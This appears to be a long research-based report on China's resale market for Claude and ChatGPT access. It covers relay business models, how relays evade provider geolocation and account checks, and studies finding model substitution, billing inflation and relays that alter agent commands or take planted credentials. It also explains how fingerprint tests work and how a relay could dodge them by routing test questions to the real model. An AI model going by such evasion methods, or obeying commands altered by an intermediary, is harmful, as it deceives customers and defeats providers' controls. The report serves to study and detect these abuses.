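Google acted against a second network, NetNut, in July 2026. It estimated that NetNut controlled at least 2 million devices and believed that many popular proxy brands were reselling access to them. *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that after the IPIDEA action, proxy operators replaced lost devices by buying capacity from competitors. Google concluded that it would have to act against several connected suppliers to do lasting damage.

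AI companies are among the customers. They scrape web pages to train models, and many websites now block the data centres where scraping programs usually run. iTnews reports that some AI companies have turned to residential proxies in response. Synthient's founder, Ben Brundage, said that AI "definitely seems to be driving demand", and attributed falling prices largely to networks of hijacked devices. None of the people quoted estimated AI's share of the demand. Still, if scraping has helped build a large, cheap supply of home IP addresses, people can also use them to try to reach AI models from countries the models' makers don't serve.

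Cloudflare, which sells bot detection and worked with Google against IPIDEA, told iTnews that it can recognise automated traffic by its behaviour, whatever IP address it comes from, so using a home IP address may not be enough to fool a website. Behavioural detection should work better on scrapers than on AI relays, because many of the requests a relay forwards come from real people doing ordinary work.

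### The 2023 limits on account sharing

Netflix next targeted people using someone else's account. In April 2022, it estimated that 100 million households were watching this way, including 30 million in the United States and Canada, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Hints at Password Sharing Crackdown, Says 100 Million Households Stream Free*. Netflix had just lost about 200,000 subscribers in a quarter.

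Netflix detects shared accounts by looking for devices outside the member's household, which it defines as the devices connected to the internet at the main place where the member watches. A list of suspicious network addresses wouldn't catch a borrower in another town, whose address is normal. Netflix identifies a household from network addresses, device identifiers and account activity, and says it doesn't use GPS. To confirm a household, the account holder may have to open a link, sent by email or text message, that expires after 15 minutes.

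Borrowers had legal alternatives. They could move their viewing history to their own account, and in many countries the account holder could pay extra to add them. In Insider Monkey's *Netflix, Inc. (NASDAQ:NFLX) Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), Netflix's co-chief executive Greg Peters compared the effect of the sharing limits to that of a price rise. Some members cancelled at first, then membership grew as borrowers signed up. In Canada, one of the first countries to get the limits, Netflix soon had more paying members than before, according to StreamTV Insider's *Netflix adds 1.75M global subscribers in Q1*.

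On May 23, 2023, Netflix extended its limits on account sharing to more than 100 countries that produced over 80 percent of its revenue. Netflix's *FINAL Q2 23 Shareholder Letter* (2023) gives the change in paid memberships by region.

| Change in paid memberships (millions) | April–June 2022 | January–March 2023 | April–June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | −1.30 | 0.10 | 1.17 |
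| Europe, Middle East and Africa | −0.77 | 0.64 | 2.43 |
| Latin America | 0.01 | −0.45 | 1.22 |
| Asia-Pacific | 1.08 | 1.46 | 1.07 |
| World | −0.97 | 1.75 | 5.89 |

Most of Netflix's new members joined late in the quarter, after its limits on account sharing took effect, which is good evidence that the limits brought many of them in. Growth did not pick up in Asia-Pacific, where Netflix did not introduce the limits in India and Indonesia until July. That fits the same explanation, although Netflix had also cut prices in both countries.

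The longer-run gains are harder to attribute to the crackdown. ABC News' *Netflix's subscriber and earnings growth gather more momentum* reported that Netflix added nearly 55 million subscribers in the two years to June 2024, but Netflix also introduced a cheaper plan with advertising during that period. Netflix's *FINAL Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* reported over 325 million paid memberships, so the crackdown evidently did no lasting harm to the business.

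Copying Netflix's household check, which flags accounts used in several places, would not be enough for an AI provider to catch relays. Even if a relay's customers are scattered across a country, their requests reach the provider from the relay's own servers or from addresses it rents. The provider has to look for signs of many users in the content and volume of an account's requests.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

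Netflix made money from limiting sharing because it could sell subscriptions to the people it cut off. A developer in Shanghai whose relay closes can't buy an official Claude account, so Anthropic gains no customer and loses whatever the relay was paying. Its commercial incentive to enforce a country ban is closer to Netflix's before 2016, when Netflix left VPN users alone. Netflix's 2023 campaign against sharing is a better guide to relays that sell discounted access in countries Anthropic already serves, where some customers would presumably pay the official price if the discount disappeared. AI providers also pay for computing power on every request, a cost Netflix largely escapes, so an account that a relay keeps busy all day on a flat monthly fee can lose the provider money.

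The studios that pressed Netflix to block VPNs could tolerate some evasion, because a few thousand determined viewers hardly reduce what a broadcaster will pay for exclusive rights. Lobato judges the block more or less effective because it made evasion a nuisance and placated the studios. Governments can make much stricter demands of AI providers than the studios made of Netflix. The American export controls of June 2026 made no allowance for even a few foreigners gaining access, and Anthropic suspended two models for everyone.

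Partial blocking is also less useful when a provider is trying to prevent a particular harm. If Anthropic wants to keep a military laboratory from using Claude, turning away 95 percent of users in China achieves little when the laboratory is among the other 5 percent. It probably would be, since it has more money, staff and reason to persist than a student does. Partial blocking works better against distillation, which requires a great many answers from the model, because closing the busiest accounts makes those answers slower and more expensive to collect.

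Netflix's practice of hiding only the licensed titles may be the easiest part of its approach for AI providers to copy. A provider that suspected an account could limit it to weaker models until the customer verified their identity. An honest customer would lose less than they would in a ban, and a company distilling the models would get less useful answers to train on.

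## The resale market for Claude and ChatGPT in China

Developers in mainland China have no official way to buy Claude, unlike Netflix's VPN users, who could eventually subscribe in their own countries. Relays and the businesses that supply them sell access instead. Qian described this market in the spring of 2026, drawing on public discussions and informal conversations. Wired's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes it similarly, but Wired interviewed her for the article, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

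Wired's reporters also spoke to academics and engineers in China who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. According to the article, people there can generally keep a ChatGPT account by using a VPN and foreign phone and payment details, but Claude users often report suspensions despite these precautions. Sellers on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, and on the messaging app Telegram offer ready-made accounts, but a buyer whose account Anthropic suspends has to find another. A relay takes on that risk for its customers, because it can move their requests to a different account.

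### From account merchants to users

The resale chain begins with merchants who register or buy accounts in bulk. Qian reports that other suppliers provide the foreign phone numbers and a way to pay from inside China. Some study the AI provider's software to learn when its checks have changed, and some recruit people in poorer countries to complete identity checks in person. These businesses produce what Tor researchers call Sybil identities and sell them wholesale.

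*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes the account pool as a separate business between the merchants and the relays. Lenhard came across the trade as an engineer on an AI gateway, a service that routes requests to different models. A pool combines dozens or hundreds of accounts behind one connection and switches to another account when a provider flags the one in use. Some of these accounts are with companies that build products on Claude or ChatGPT, not with Anthropic or OpenAI. A provider could therefore police its own customers perfectly and still supply relays through a business partner that checked less carefully.

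The relay turns this supply into a service developers can use. It collects payment, issues invoices and answers questions in WeChat customer groups. Most customers can pay in yuan, but Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that 40 of 100 services surveyed also took cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which are designed to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Chainalysis sells cryptocurrency-tracing tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

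Relays sell to individual programmers, to companies that use Claude internally and to developers who build it into their own products. They also sell wholesale to smaller resellers, who repackage access for individual customers on Taobao. Up to four businesses may therefore stand between a user and Anthropic: an account merchant, a pool, a relay and a sub-reseller.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that Chinese AI labs also reach Claude through commercial services that resell access. A relay may send a lab's requests through the same accounts as those of its ordinary customers, which could help disguise the lab.

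Chainalysis found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise above normal in the days after an American company releases a new model. That would fit the idea that people use relays to get the best model available, and not only because relays are cheap. But Chainalysis says its data can't confirm the cause. Relays might also cut their prices or advertise more when a new model comes out.

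### Why few sellers run the whole chain

Qian found that almost nobody operates the full chain and that most participants control one or two links. The division is less clear in Lenhard's account, where many operators run both a pool and a relay, and members of the forum he studied often use the two terms interchangeably. The two findings are compatible if those operators still buy their accounts and phone numbers from someone else. However, neither researcher counted how many businesses fill each role, and Lenhard's main source was a single forum thread, according to Willison's summary of his study (2026).

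Specialising makes commercial sense because one account merchant can supply many relays, and the contacts needed to get foreign phone numbers in bulk are little help in answering programmers' questions. A relay operator who buys accounts from a merchant also needs very little money to start. China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* ("Is this effortless business about to cool off?", 2026) interviewed several operators under pseudonyms. One of them, Mo Li, estimated that 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $700) was enough to start.

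Almost every relay Lenhard examined ran on one of two free, open-source programs, which other companies use legitimately to share their own accounts among staff. China Newsweek recounts an earlier report about a factory worker who opened a relay by following a tutorial. Customers eventually paid him between 1,000 and more than 10,000 yuan a day, although the magazine doesn't give his costs.

This division of labour makes the market hard to close one relay at a time. If Anthropic suspends a relay's accounts, the merchants who supplied them still have other accounts to sell, and the customers still want Claude. Qian thinks suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (Ahn, 2026), a ZDNet Korea column on China's grey market in AI access, describes separate businesses that replace suspended accounts within 24 hours.

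But one supplier's decision can affect every relay it serves. Another operator in the China Newsweek article, Tang Ke, said his supplier had recently stopped accepting resellers that lacked a business registration for internet services. He had already read that police had detained a relay operator in Shanghai, and had concluded that his old way of working might be finished. If many small relays depend on the same few suppliers, pressure on those suppliers would disrupt resale more than closing the relays individually. Google reached a similar conclusion about residential proxies.

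Nobody has a good count of the sellers. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported in October 2026, based on a single occupant's account, that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold access to Claude and other American models. Later articles, including *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026), repeat the figure, but they cite The Information and don't confirm it independently.

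The national estimate has changed as news outlets have repeated it. Ahn reports The Information's figure as between thousands and tens of thousands of resellers. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), which relies on a South Korean newspaper's summary, gives it as tens of thousands. Because start-up costs are so low, any count would also depend on whether it included people who sell to a handful of customers for a few weeks.

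Some resellers have adopted more elaborate methods as providers have tightened their controls. IANS reports that resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or with Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Claude. This fits the prediction that each new check creates work for specialists. Stricter checks may also favour larger sellers, since setting up a foreign company costs more than buying a few accounts. If so, the market could end up with fewer independent suppliers.

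### How far below the official price

Relays usually charge a fraction of the provider's official price, which operators call the multiplier. Customers buy credit, and a relay with a multiplier of 0.1 deducts 10 cents for usage that would officially cost a dollar. According to China Newsweek, one advertisement on a short-video site promised "pure-blood" Claude with a free trial and a multiplier of 0.07. Mo Li said that competitors went as low as 0.03, and that relays which stayed out of the price war got no customers.

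The table converts the published prices into percentages of the official price, at about seven yuan to the dollar.

| Source | What the price refers to | Share of official price |
|---|---|---|
| Qian | Usual rate, 1 yuan for a dollar's worth of use | About 14% |
| Qian | The lowest prices | 5–10% |
| China Newsweek | Multipliers of 0.03 and 0.07 | 3–7% |
| Lenhard | The ten cheapest of 49 relays | 2–6% |
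| Lenhard | One package, 425 yuan for $3,333 of use | Just under 2% |

Lenhard's percentages are lower partly because they come from the cheapest relays on his list, so they don't contradict Qian's usual rate. His article gives the price of the package as $0.13 per dollar, but 425 divided by 3,333 is 0.13 yuan, which is less than two cents.

Ordinary resale can't produce discounts like these, because the reseller adds a fee to what the provider charges. China Newsweek describes an American company that offers more than 400 models through one connection and charges a 5 percent fee. A relay that sells Claude for a tenth of the official price has to get it for even less, deliver something cheaper, or earn money in another way. Qian reports that Chinese developers describe combining these methods as getting three meals from one fish.

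### Buying access for less than it sells for

A relay's simplest source of income is the markup, the difference between what it pays for access and what it charges. Relays can get cheap access from new customers' free credit, discounts for companies and universities, and other people's unused allowances. They can also resell the usage allowance that comes with an Anthropic subscription. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, and the same usage would cost far more through the API, which charges for each unit of text the model reads or writes.

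A relay that divides one subscription among many customers can use up most of that allowance. Mo Li said that one of his accounts had served dozens of people in a single day. What the access costs the relay then depends on how much it can use before the provider closes the account:

cost per dollar of official usage = subscription fee ÷ official value of the usage obtained

Suppose a $200 subscription allows usage that would cost $4,000 through the API. If the relay uses the whole allowance, each official dollar costs it 5 cents, and it can sell at 10 cents and double its money. If the provider closes the account after the relay has used a quarter of the allowance, the cost rises to 20 cents and the relay loses money on every request. It breaks even at half the allowance. (The $200 fee is real, but the value of the allowance is only for illustration, and the calculation leaves out the cost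 of obtaining the account.)

Snowflake benefits from rapid turnover, but relay operators who pay for their accounts want them to last. A provider can therefore make relays more expensive to run by closing accounts sooner, even if it doesn't find them all.

Closing an account early costs a relay little if the relay got the account through fraud. An account bought with a stolen card costs almost nothing, and Lenhard reports that some operators use an account and then have the card company reverse the payment. Mo Li thinks any relay whose costs are below a tenth of the official price is probably using illicit sources, though he was talking about his competitors.

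The markup is well documented. Prices are public, operators have described how they share accounts, and Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found sellers exploiting free trials in underground markets that aren't specific to China. The mix of supply sources is much less certain. Qian couldn't establish how much came from stolen or fraudulent cards and how much from shared subscriptions and free credit.

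Some relays probably pay close to the official price. Wired describes relays that buy API access abroad and resell it to start-ups and other professional users who want more reliable service. A reseller that signs a business contract through a shell company would have similar costs, minus any discount it could negotiate. These sellers can't match a multiplier of 0.03 by honest means, so the cheapest relays and the most dependable ones may be different kinds of business.

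### Cheaper models and extra usage

A relay can also make more money through model substitution, serving a different model from the one the customer paid for. Since the relay labels each answer, it can send a request for Claude Opus to a smaller Claude model or a Chinese one and present the result as Opus. This can save the relay a lot of money, and a customer with an easy request may not notice the difference. Zhang and colleagues' audit of relays documented substitution, so the evidence for it isn't limited to customers' complaints.

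Relays can also make customers pay for more usage. In a long programming session, every request to the model includes the same files and instructions. Providers charge much less for text they still have stored from a recent request. When a relay moves the customer to another account, that stored copy is no longer available, and the customer pays the full rate for the same text again. The total bill can therefore be higher than the low unit price suggests. For example, if switching accounts doubled the chargeable usage, a customer with a 90 percent discount would pay 20 percent of the official price for the job.

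Qian treats part of this extra usage as an unavoidable result of switching accounts, so a relay can cost more than its advertised multiplier suggests even without deliberate overcharging. Developers suspect some relay operators of inflating usage on purpose, but she found it hard to tell the difference from outside.

### Selling the logs

A relay may also earn money from the requests and answers it stores. Logs of programming work suit distillation because they can contain a company's code, the model's attempts to change it and evidence of which attempts worked. Qian reports that several Chinese developers say relays resell access mainly to attract customers and make their real profit from the customers' data.

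In the spring, Qian still regarded systematic log sales as unverified. She had found collections of Claude's answers online, but their origin was unclear and they might not have come from a relay. China Newsweek reports that the security ministry warned in June that some relays were selling users' data to model developers. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told the magazine that people were packaging complete conversations to sell to these developers. The article names no buyer in either case.

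In September, according to Ahn, Anthropic accused SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, of buying records of users' conversations with Claude from a data vendor and using them for distillation. The users had reached Claude through a relay service, which stored the conversations. Anthropic also accused MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, of running a relay through a separate business that didn't disclose the connection. That relay sold Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not MiniMax's own. Ahn discloses that he helps MiniMax enter the South Korean market.

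Anthropic's allegation about SenseTime identifies a buyer and describes a route from relay to training data, which the earlier claims did not. But Anthropic is in dispute with SenseTime, and its allegation doesn't establish how many relays sell logs or what they earn. The MiniMax allegation raises the possibility that labs collect logs through relays they own instead of buying them.

A low price is weak evidence that a relay sells its logs. Qian argues that relays need this extra income to charge 5 or 10 percent, but in the illustration above a shared subscription reaches 5 percent without it, and fraudulent accounts or substituted models could lower the price further. An anonymous member of the forum Lenhard studied called distillation a multi-billion-yuan industry and said many people had made millions from it, but Lenhard didn't report any financial accounts or contracts to support this.

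A customer should probably assume that any relay can sell its logs, even an expensive one, because charging more doesn't stop an operator from keeping a copy.

### Free access repackaged as an API

Some people repackage AI access without selling it. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied projects that turn the free use offered through a company's website or app into an independent API. They call this freeloading when it goes beyond what the company permits. In November 2026 they found 513 such projects on GitHub, drawing on 64 AI services.

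Ninety-three percent of the projects dated from 2026. The number of new projects per month rose from 41 in July to 91 in September, then fell to 84 in October. Some of this growth may not be real, because the study covered only projects that were still public, and earlier ones may have disappeared. Many new projects also contained older code. In 283 of them, the code's history began before the project did, and 90 shared part of their history with at least one other project.

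The ten most popular of the 513 projects held 89 percent of all the stars, which are public bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. The most popular project had 75,841 stars, while the median project had one. Stars don't measure use, but they suggest that most of the projects attracted hardly anyone. Of 199 projects the researchers could follow for three full months after the month of their creation, 110 received no further changes in that time.

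The services' rules seem to have had little deterrent effect. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access, account sharing or passing the service on to others. The study doesn't show how often the services enforce these terms.

These figures don't show how many paid relays exist or how fast their number is growing. Hou and colleagues counted pieces of software, many of which a programmer could run for personal use. They also excluded access that came only from paid subscriptions or developer APIs, both of which paid relays rely on heavily. Relays also have customers, prices and accounts to replace, and someone who publishes code on GitHub may have none of these.

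In April 2026, the maintainer of one project that repackaged DeepSeek's free website complained that operators were registering accounts in bulk and using the software to serve other people. DeepSeek's website was the source for 105 projects, compared with 37 for ChatGPT's. People in China can use DeepSeek legally, so these programmers presumably wanted a free API rather than a way around a country ban. Some demand for relays would likewise survive if Anthropic and OpenAI opened their services to China.

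### Public sellers, hidden accounts

Relays advertise openly. Dagher and colleagues list GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, and China Newsweek describes many advertisements on short-video sites. The censor would block a Tor bridge advertised this openly, because it controls the connection to the bridge.

Anthropic has no control over the connection between a Chinese customer and a relay. It can read the relay's advertisement and buy access, but it can't order Taobao to remove the listing or a Chinese internet company to block the site. To cut off the relay, Anthropic has to find the accounts the relay uses to reach Claude, which the advertisement doesn't reveal. The relay can therefore advertise openly as long as it hides those accounts from Anthropic.

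The Chinese government could block a relay's website, as it blocks those of foreign newspapers, and it can also act against the people who run the relay. Relays advertise openly because the authorities have mostly left them alone. If that changed, publicity that is safe as far as Anthropic is concerned could become dangerous, and a well-known relay with thousands of customers would be hard to hide.

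Relays and Tor also grow by different means. Volunteers run Snowflake's proxies and many of Tor's bridges, and organisations such as the Open Technology Fund pay for anti-censorship software. Neither kind of support increases automatically when more people need help, and Snowflake had fewer available proxies during the surge in use from Iran in June 2025. A relay can use the money from new customers to buy more accounts, so it can expand quickly as long as each account earns more than it costs.

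The same profit motive can make a relay close quickly. Relay operators have little reason to continue at a loss, unlike volunteers, who may run a proxy for years without earning anything from it. China Newsweek reported complaints from some customers that operators had disappeared with their money. Cheaper official models could also reduce demand for relays. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student in California who has studied relays, told the magazine that low prices alone would become less attractive as the main AI companies cut theirs.

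Many people get past censorship with commercial VPNs, which are also run for profit. VPN companies can cheat their customers too, and some free VPNs have turned users' home connections into residential proxies. But a VPN operator usually can't fully read the encrypted traffic it carries, while an AI relay handles the text of every request and can alter the answer. The relay's operator therefore has more ways to profit at the customer's expense than a VPN company or a Snowflake volunteer.

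Relays sell to anyone who pays, and customers have to judge whether the seller is honest, whereas systems such as rBridge are designed to assess whether users are honest. Some relays also run affiliate programmes that reward people for bringing in customers, while rBridge users must spend earned credits to invite a friend.

Customers use public rankings instead of personal invitations. Qian found lists that rank the leading relays by current price and uptime, and Lenhard found price-comparison sites. Sellers who keep failing or charge too much probably lose customers as a result. The rankings also direct new customers to relays that are already doing well, which could concentrate the market even as small sellers keep appearing. Because an operator can lower the price by substituting a cheaper model, a list that favors low prices without testing the answers may send customers to the operators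 most likely to deceive them.

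## Whether resold access delivers the model it advertises

Anyone who buys Claude through a relay depends on the relay to deliver it. The real savings are smaller than the large advertised discounts if customers get worse answers or padded bills, or have their passwords stolen.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a relay replaces the customer's key with a key from one of its own accounts before forwarding a request. The connections on both sides are encrypted, but the relay has to decrypt the request in between, so it can read everything, add instructions, shorten the request, choose a cheaper model or edit the answer.

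Customers can't easily check which model they are using, because the relay controls the model name, usage count and bill they see. Asking the model what it is doesn't help, because the relay can instruct it to give the expected reply. Comparing one answer with an official one doesn't help much, since the same model often answers the same question differently, and most customers in China have no official account to compare with. Even the seller may not know which model answered if it bought its access from another reseller.

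### Seventeen services in the code of 187 papers

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, found relays by reading researchers' code. Of 2,113 papers with published code from two leading 2024 AI conferences, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of those used at least one unofficial service. The team then searched GitHub for the addresses of those services, found more projects and services, and repeated the search until nothing new turned up. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Fifteen of the services belonged to individuals whose identity nobody could verify.

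Between September and December 2025, the team tested three of the more popular services, using eight models from each. They gave the same questions to all 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service) and to the official versions.

The worst result was on medical exam questions, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent correctly through the official API and about 37 percent through each of the three relays. On a test of legal reasoning, it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the relays. The gap was much smaller on difficult maths and science questions, where one service averaged 2.6 points below the official models and another averaged 9.8 points below.

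The team also used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions and identifies the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints most closely matched a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but unusually weakly. One service's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Qwen2.5-7B scores 43 percent on graduate-level science questions and the real GPT-4o-mini scores 45 percent, which means many customers would never notice the switch. The gap is larger on competition maths, where Qwen2.5-7B scores 3 percent and GPT-4o-mini scores 14 percent.

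Model substitution doesn't explain the medical results, because all three relays' Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real one in the LLMmap test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. This is possible, but a second statistical test found no difference from the official model on competition maths, where less reasoning should do the most harm. The three relays agreed with the official model on almost the same share of medical questions, between 49.57 and 49.65 percent, so they may have been buying from the same supplier, though the study couldn't establish this.

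Another result casts doubt on LLMmap itself. It identified the GPT-5 offered by two services as GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, yet these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition maths. A model that small could hardly have scored so high, so LLMmap probably misidentified them.

### How fingerprint tests work

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that identifies a model by its answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge. One example is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, an industrial chemical, for which one model keeps giving the same answer and others often give a different one. Easier questions, such as the boiling point of water, don't distinguish models because nearly all of them answer correctly, and if a fact is too obscure, a model's answer changes each time. A wrong answer identifies a model as well as a right one,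 provided the model gives it consistently.

The tester first collects a few hundred such questions from the official model, then asks them again to see how often it contradicts itself. From this the tester calculates p₀, a cautious upper limit on the official model's rate of disagreement with its own earlier answers. The relay then gets the same n questions. If k of its answers differ from the stored ones, the test calculates

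P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀

and flags the relay if the result is below 5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, contradicted itself on 4.3 percent of 681 questions, which gives a p₀ of about 6.4 percent, or 44 answers. One relay platform's Opus gave different answers to 19.7 percent, or about 134.

In controlled trials, the test caught all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense and wrongly flagged none of the 16 endpoints that served the advertised model. On eleven real relay platforms, it flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, ten of which were selling Claude. Seven of the platforms sold Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the cheap version on five of them and the expensive version on one. Comparing prices within a platform gives better evidence than comparing unrelated sellers that low prices go with worse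 service. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy, but they had only 24 endpoints from three services.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used even simpler questions, repeatedly asking models to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so if the official model picks 7 far more often than the relay's model does, the two are behaving differently. Asking five such questions 50 times each was enough to tell 16 models apart reliably. For the four models whose costs the team calculated, each test cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

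A mismatch shows that the resold model behaves differently from the official one, but not why. Miao and colleagues' test rejected a genuine DeepSeek model in at least 99 of 100 trials when they changed its instructions, for example by telling it to answer in lowercase. Fang and colleagues' test was less affected by changed instructions, but it still rejected a genuine model that had been told to give approximate answers. The official model can also change. Over six months, the rate at which one Chinese model contradicted its stored answers rose from 4.2 to 16.5 percent, so a test using old reference answers could have wrongly flagged a relay that was serving the official model.

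Passing the test doesn't prove that a relay always uses the advertised model either. A relay that recognises the test questions can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. It can also use the cheaper model for only some requests. In Fang and colleagues' simulations, a relay had to switch models on between 15 and 55 percent of requests, depending on the models, before two rounds of testing would catch it 95 percent of the time.

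The tests also differ in how often they accuse honest sellers. Zhang and colleagues checked LLMmap on endpoints they controlled and found that it wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest ones and missed 5 percent of substitutions. In Fang and colleagues' trials, it wrongly flagged 5 of 16, or 31 percent, though they were adapting a rival's tool and may not have got the best out of it. If a test flags a share F of endpoints, catches a share d of the substitutions and wrongly flags a share f of the honest endpoints, the true share of substitutions is

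(F − f) / (d − f)

Zhang and colleagues flagged 11 of the 24 endpoints. Under their error rates, that implies about 11 substitutions. Under the 31 percent false alarm rate, it implies about five, assuming the tool missed none. Substitution was probably common at the three services in either case, but its rate is less certain than the figure of 45.83 percent suggests.

### Twenty relays, tested twice

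In October 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same and one charged more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version could answer and at least two of three cheaper models usually couldn't. They asked each question five times and flagged a relay if its accuracy differed from the official model's by more than chance would explain.

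The test flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 7 percent of the time, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Some individual relays, however, differed from the official model by far more than chance could explain. One cheap relay's Opus 5 answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, while the official model answered all of them correctly.

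The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine were flagged both times, two only the second time, and five only the first, including three that had been borderline. One relay that charged the official price matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round but scored 25 points below it in the second. Some of its answers stated that nobody had yet won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, while others to the same question were correct. The relay may have started sending some requests to an older model. A customer who tested it only in the first round would have missed the change.

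For identical requests, five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. On one question, the official API counted 36 tokens and three relays counted about 4,400. The relays may have been adding long hidden instructions to every request or inflating the count. The largest surplus came from a relay that seemed to present its customers' requests as coming from a coding program, which would be consistent with reselling subscriptions meant for such a program.

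Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six relays, and all six charged exactly what their reported usage implied. Only one of the six was among the five relays with large surpluses. At that relay, cached input made up about 29 percent of the charges for GPT-6 Astra, and nearly all of that input was unexplained. A customer who checked only the price per token would not have noticed the problem.

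Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, found similar variation among ten commercial services. Their classifier identified 97 percent of the official GPT-5's answers as coming from GPT-5, but for the services that share ranged from 13 to 97 percent. Eight of the ten charged what their published prices and reported usage implied, while one overcharged by 7.6 percent and another by 62.8 percent.

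Zhang and colleagues flagged 11 of 24 endpoints, and Wu and colleagues flagged nine of 20 relays. These counts can't be combined into a single rate for relays. The 24 endpoints belong to only three businesses, while the 20 relays are separate services. Zhang and colleagues found their endpoints through academic code, much of it written in China. Wu and colleagues required an English-language site that took credit cards or PayPal, and they sent every request from the United States, so they excluded many of the relays that Chinese developers use. The two teams also tested different models a year apart and defined failure differently. Neither sampled at random, so nobody knows what share of all relays substitute models.

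### Altered commands and stolen credentials

Relays can do more damage when the customer is using an AI agent, a program in which a model works through a task by issuing commands. A coding agent's commands run on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions. If the relay changes an installation command to install different software, the agent may run the altered command.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones for malicious behavior. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen relays touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one used a planted private key to take cryptocurrency. Two relays attacked only under certain conditions to avoid detection, so a short test might have missed them.

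Wu and colleagues found no confirmed cases of injected code in 3,332 responses to harmless requests for code and setup instructions. The two results are compatible, because if one paid relay in 28 tampers with commands, a sample of 20 relays has about a 48 percent chance of including none that do. Wu and colleagues also sent single requests with no credentials to steal and no agent to carry out commands, so a relay that waited for a valuable target would have gone undetected. Four relays returned commands even though the request had turned them off, but only in the first round, and this may have been a technical fault.

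An honest relay can expose its customers too. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoys, and other people's traffic was soon passing through them. The decoys handled 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 sessions, the agent was already running without asking its user for approval. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of a popular open-source routing program to collect credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

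### Free VPNs and malicious Tor exits

Users of circumvention tools have dealt with dishonest intermediaries for years. Facebook's free VPN, Onavo Protect, promised to keep people's data safe while giving Facebook information about which other apps they used. In 2023 an Australian court ordered two of the company's subsidiaries to pay a total of A$20 million for failing to disclose this data collection properly.

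Tor passes traffic to websites through volunteers' servers called exits, which can read anything that isn't encrypted. In 2007 Dan Egerstad, a Swedish security researcher, ran five exits and published the passwords he had collected for 100 embassy and government email accounts. In 2020 a researcher known as nusenu reported that one group had controlled about 23 percent of Tor's exit capacity and was stripping the encryption from some connections to replace Bitcoin addresses and redirect payments to itself.

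Tor users now have better protection than relay customers. Most websites encrypt their traffic all the way to the visitor's browser, which checks that it is talking to the real site, so a malicious exit usually sees only scrambled data. Liu and colleagues point out that no AI provider offers an equivalent way to check that an answer has passed through an intermediary unchanged. Researchers can also fetch the same web page with and without a suspect exit and compare the copies, while testing an AI relay takes hundreds of questions and statistical analysis of the answers. The people who maintain Tor's server list can remove a bad exit for everybody, but nobody can do this for AI relays.

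AI providers could sign their models' answers so that customers could verify them. But a provider trying to stop resale has little reason to do this for relay customers, since a signature would help honest relays prove that their product is genuine.

### What happens to research that used relays

A paper that reports a result for GPT-5 is wrong if the answers came from another model, and its authors and readers may be unable to tell. Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun any of the 187 papers, partly to avoid identifying the researchers, so the number with wrong results is unknown. The services may also have behaved differently when the papers' authors used them.

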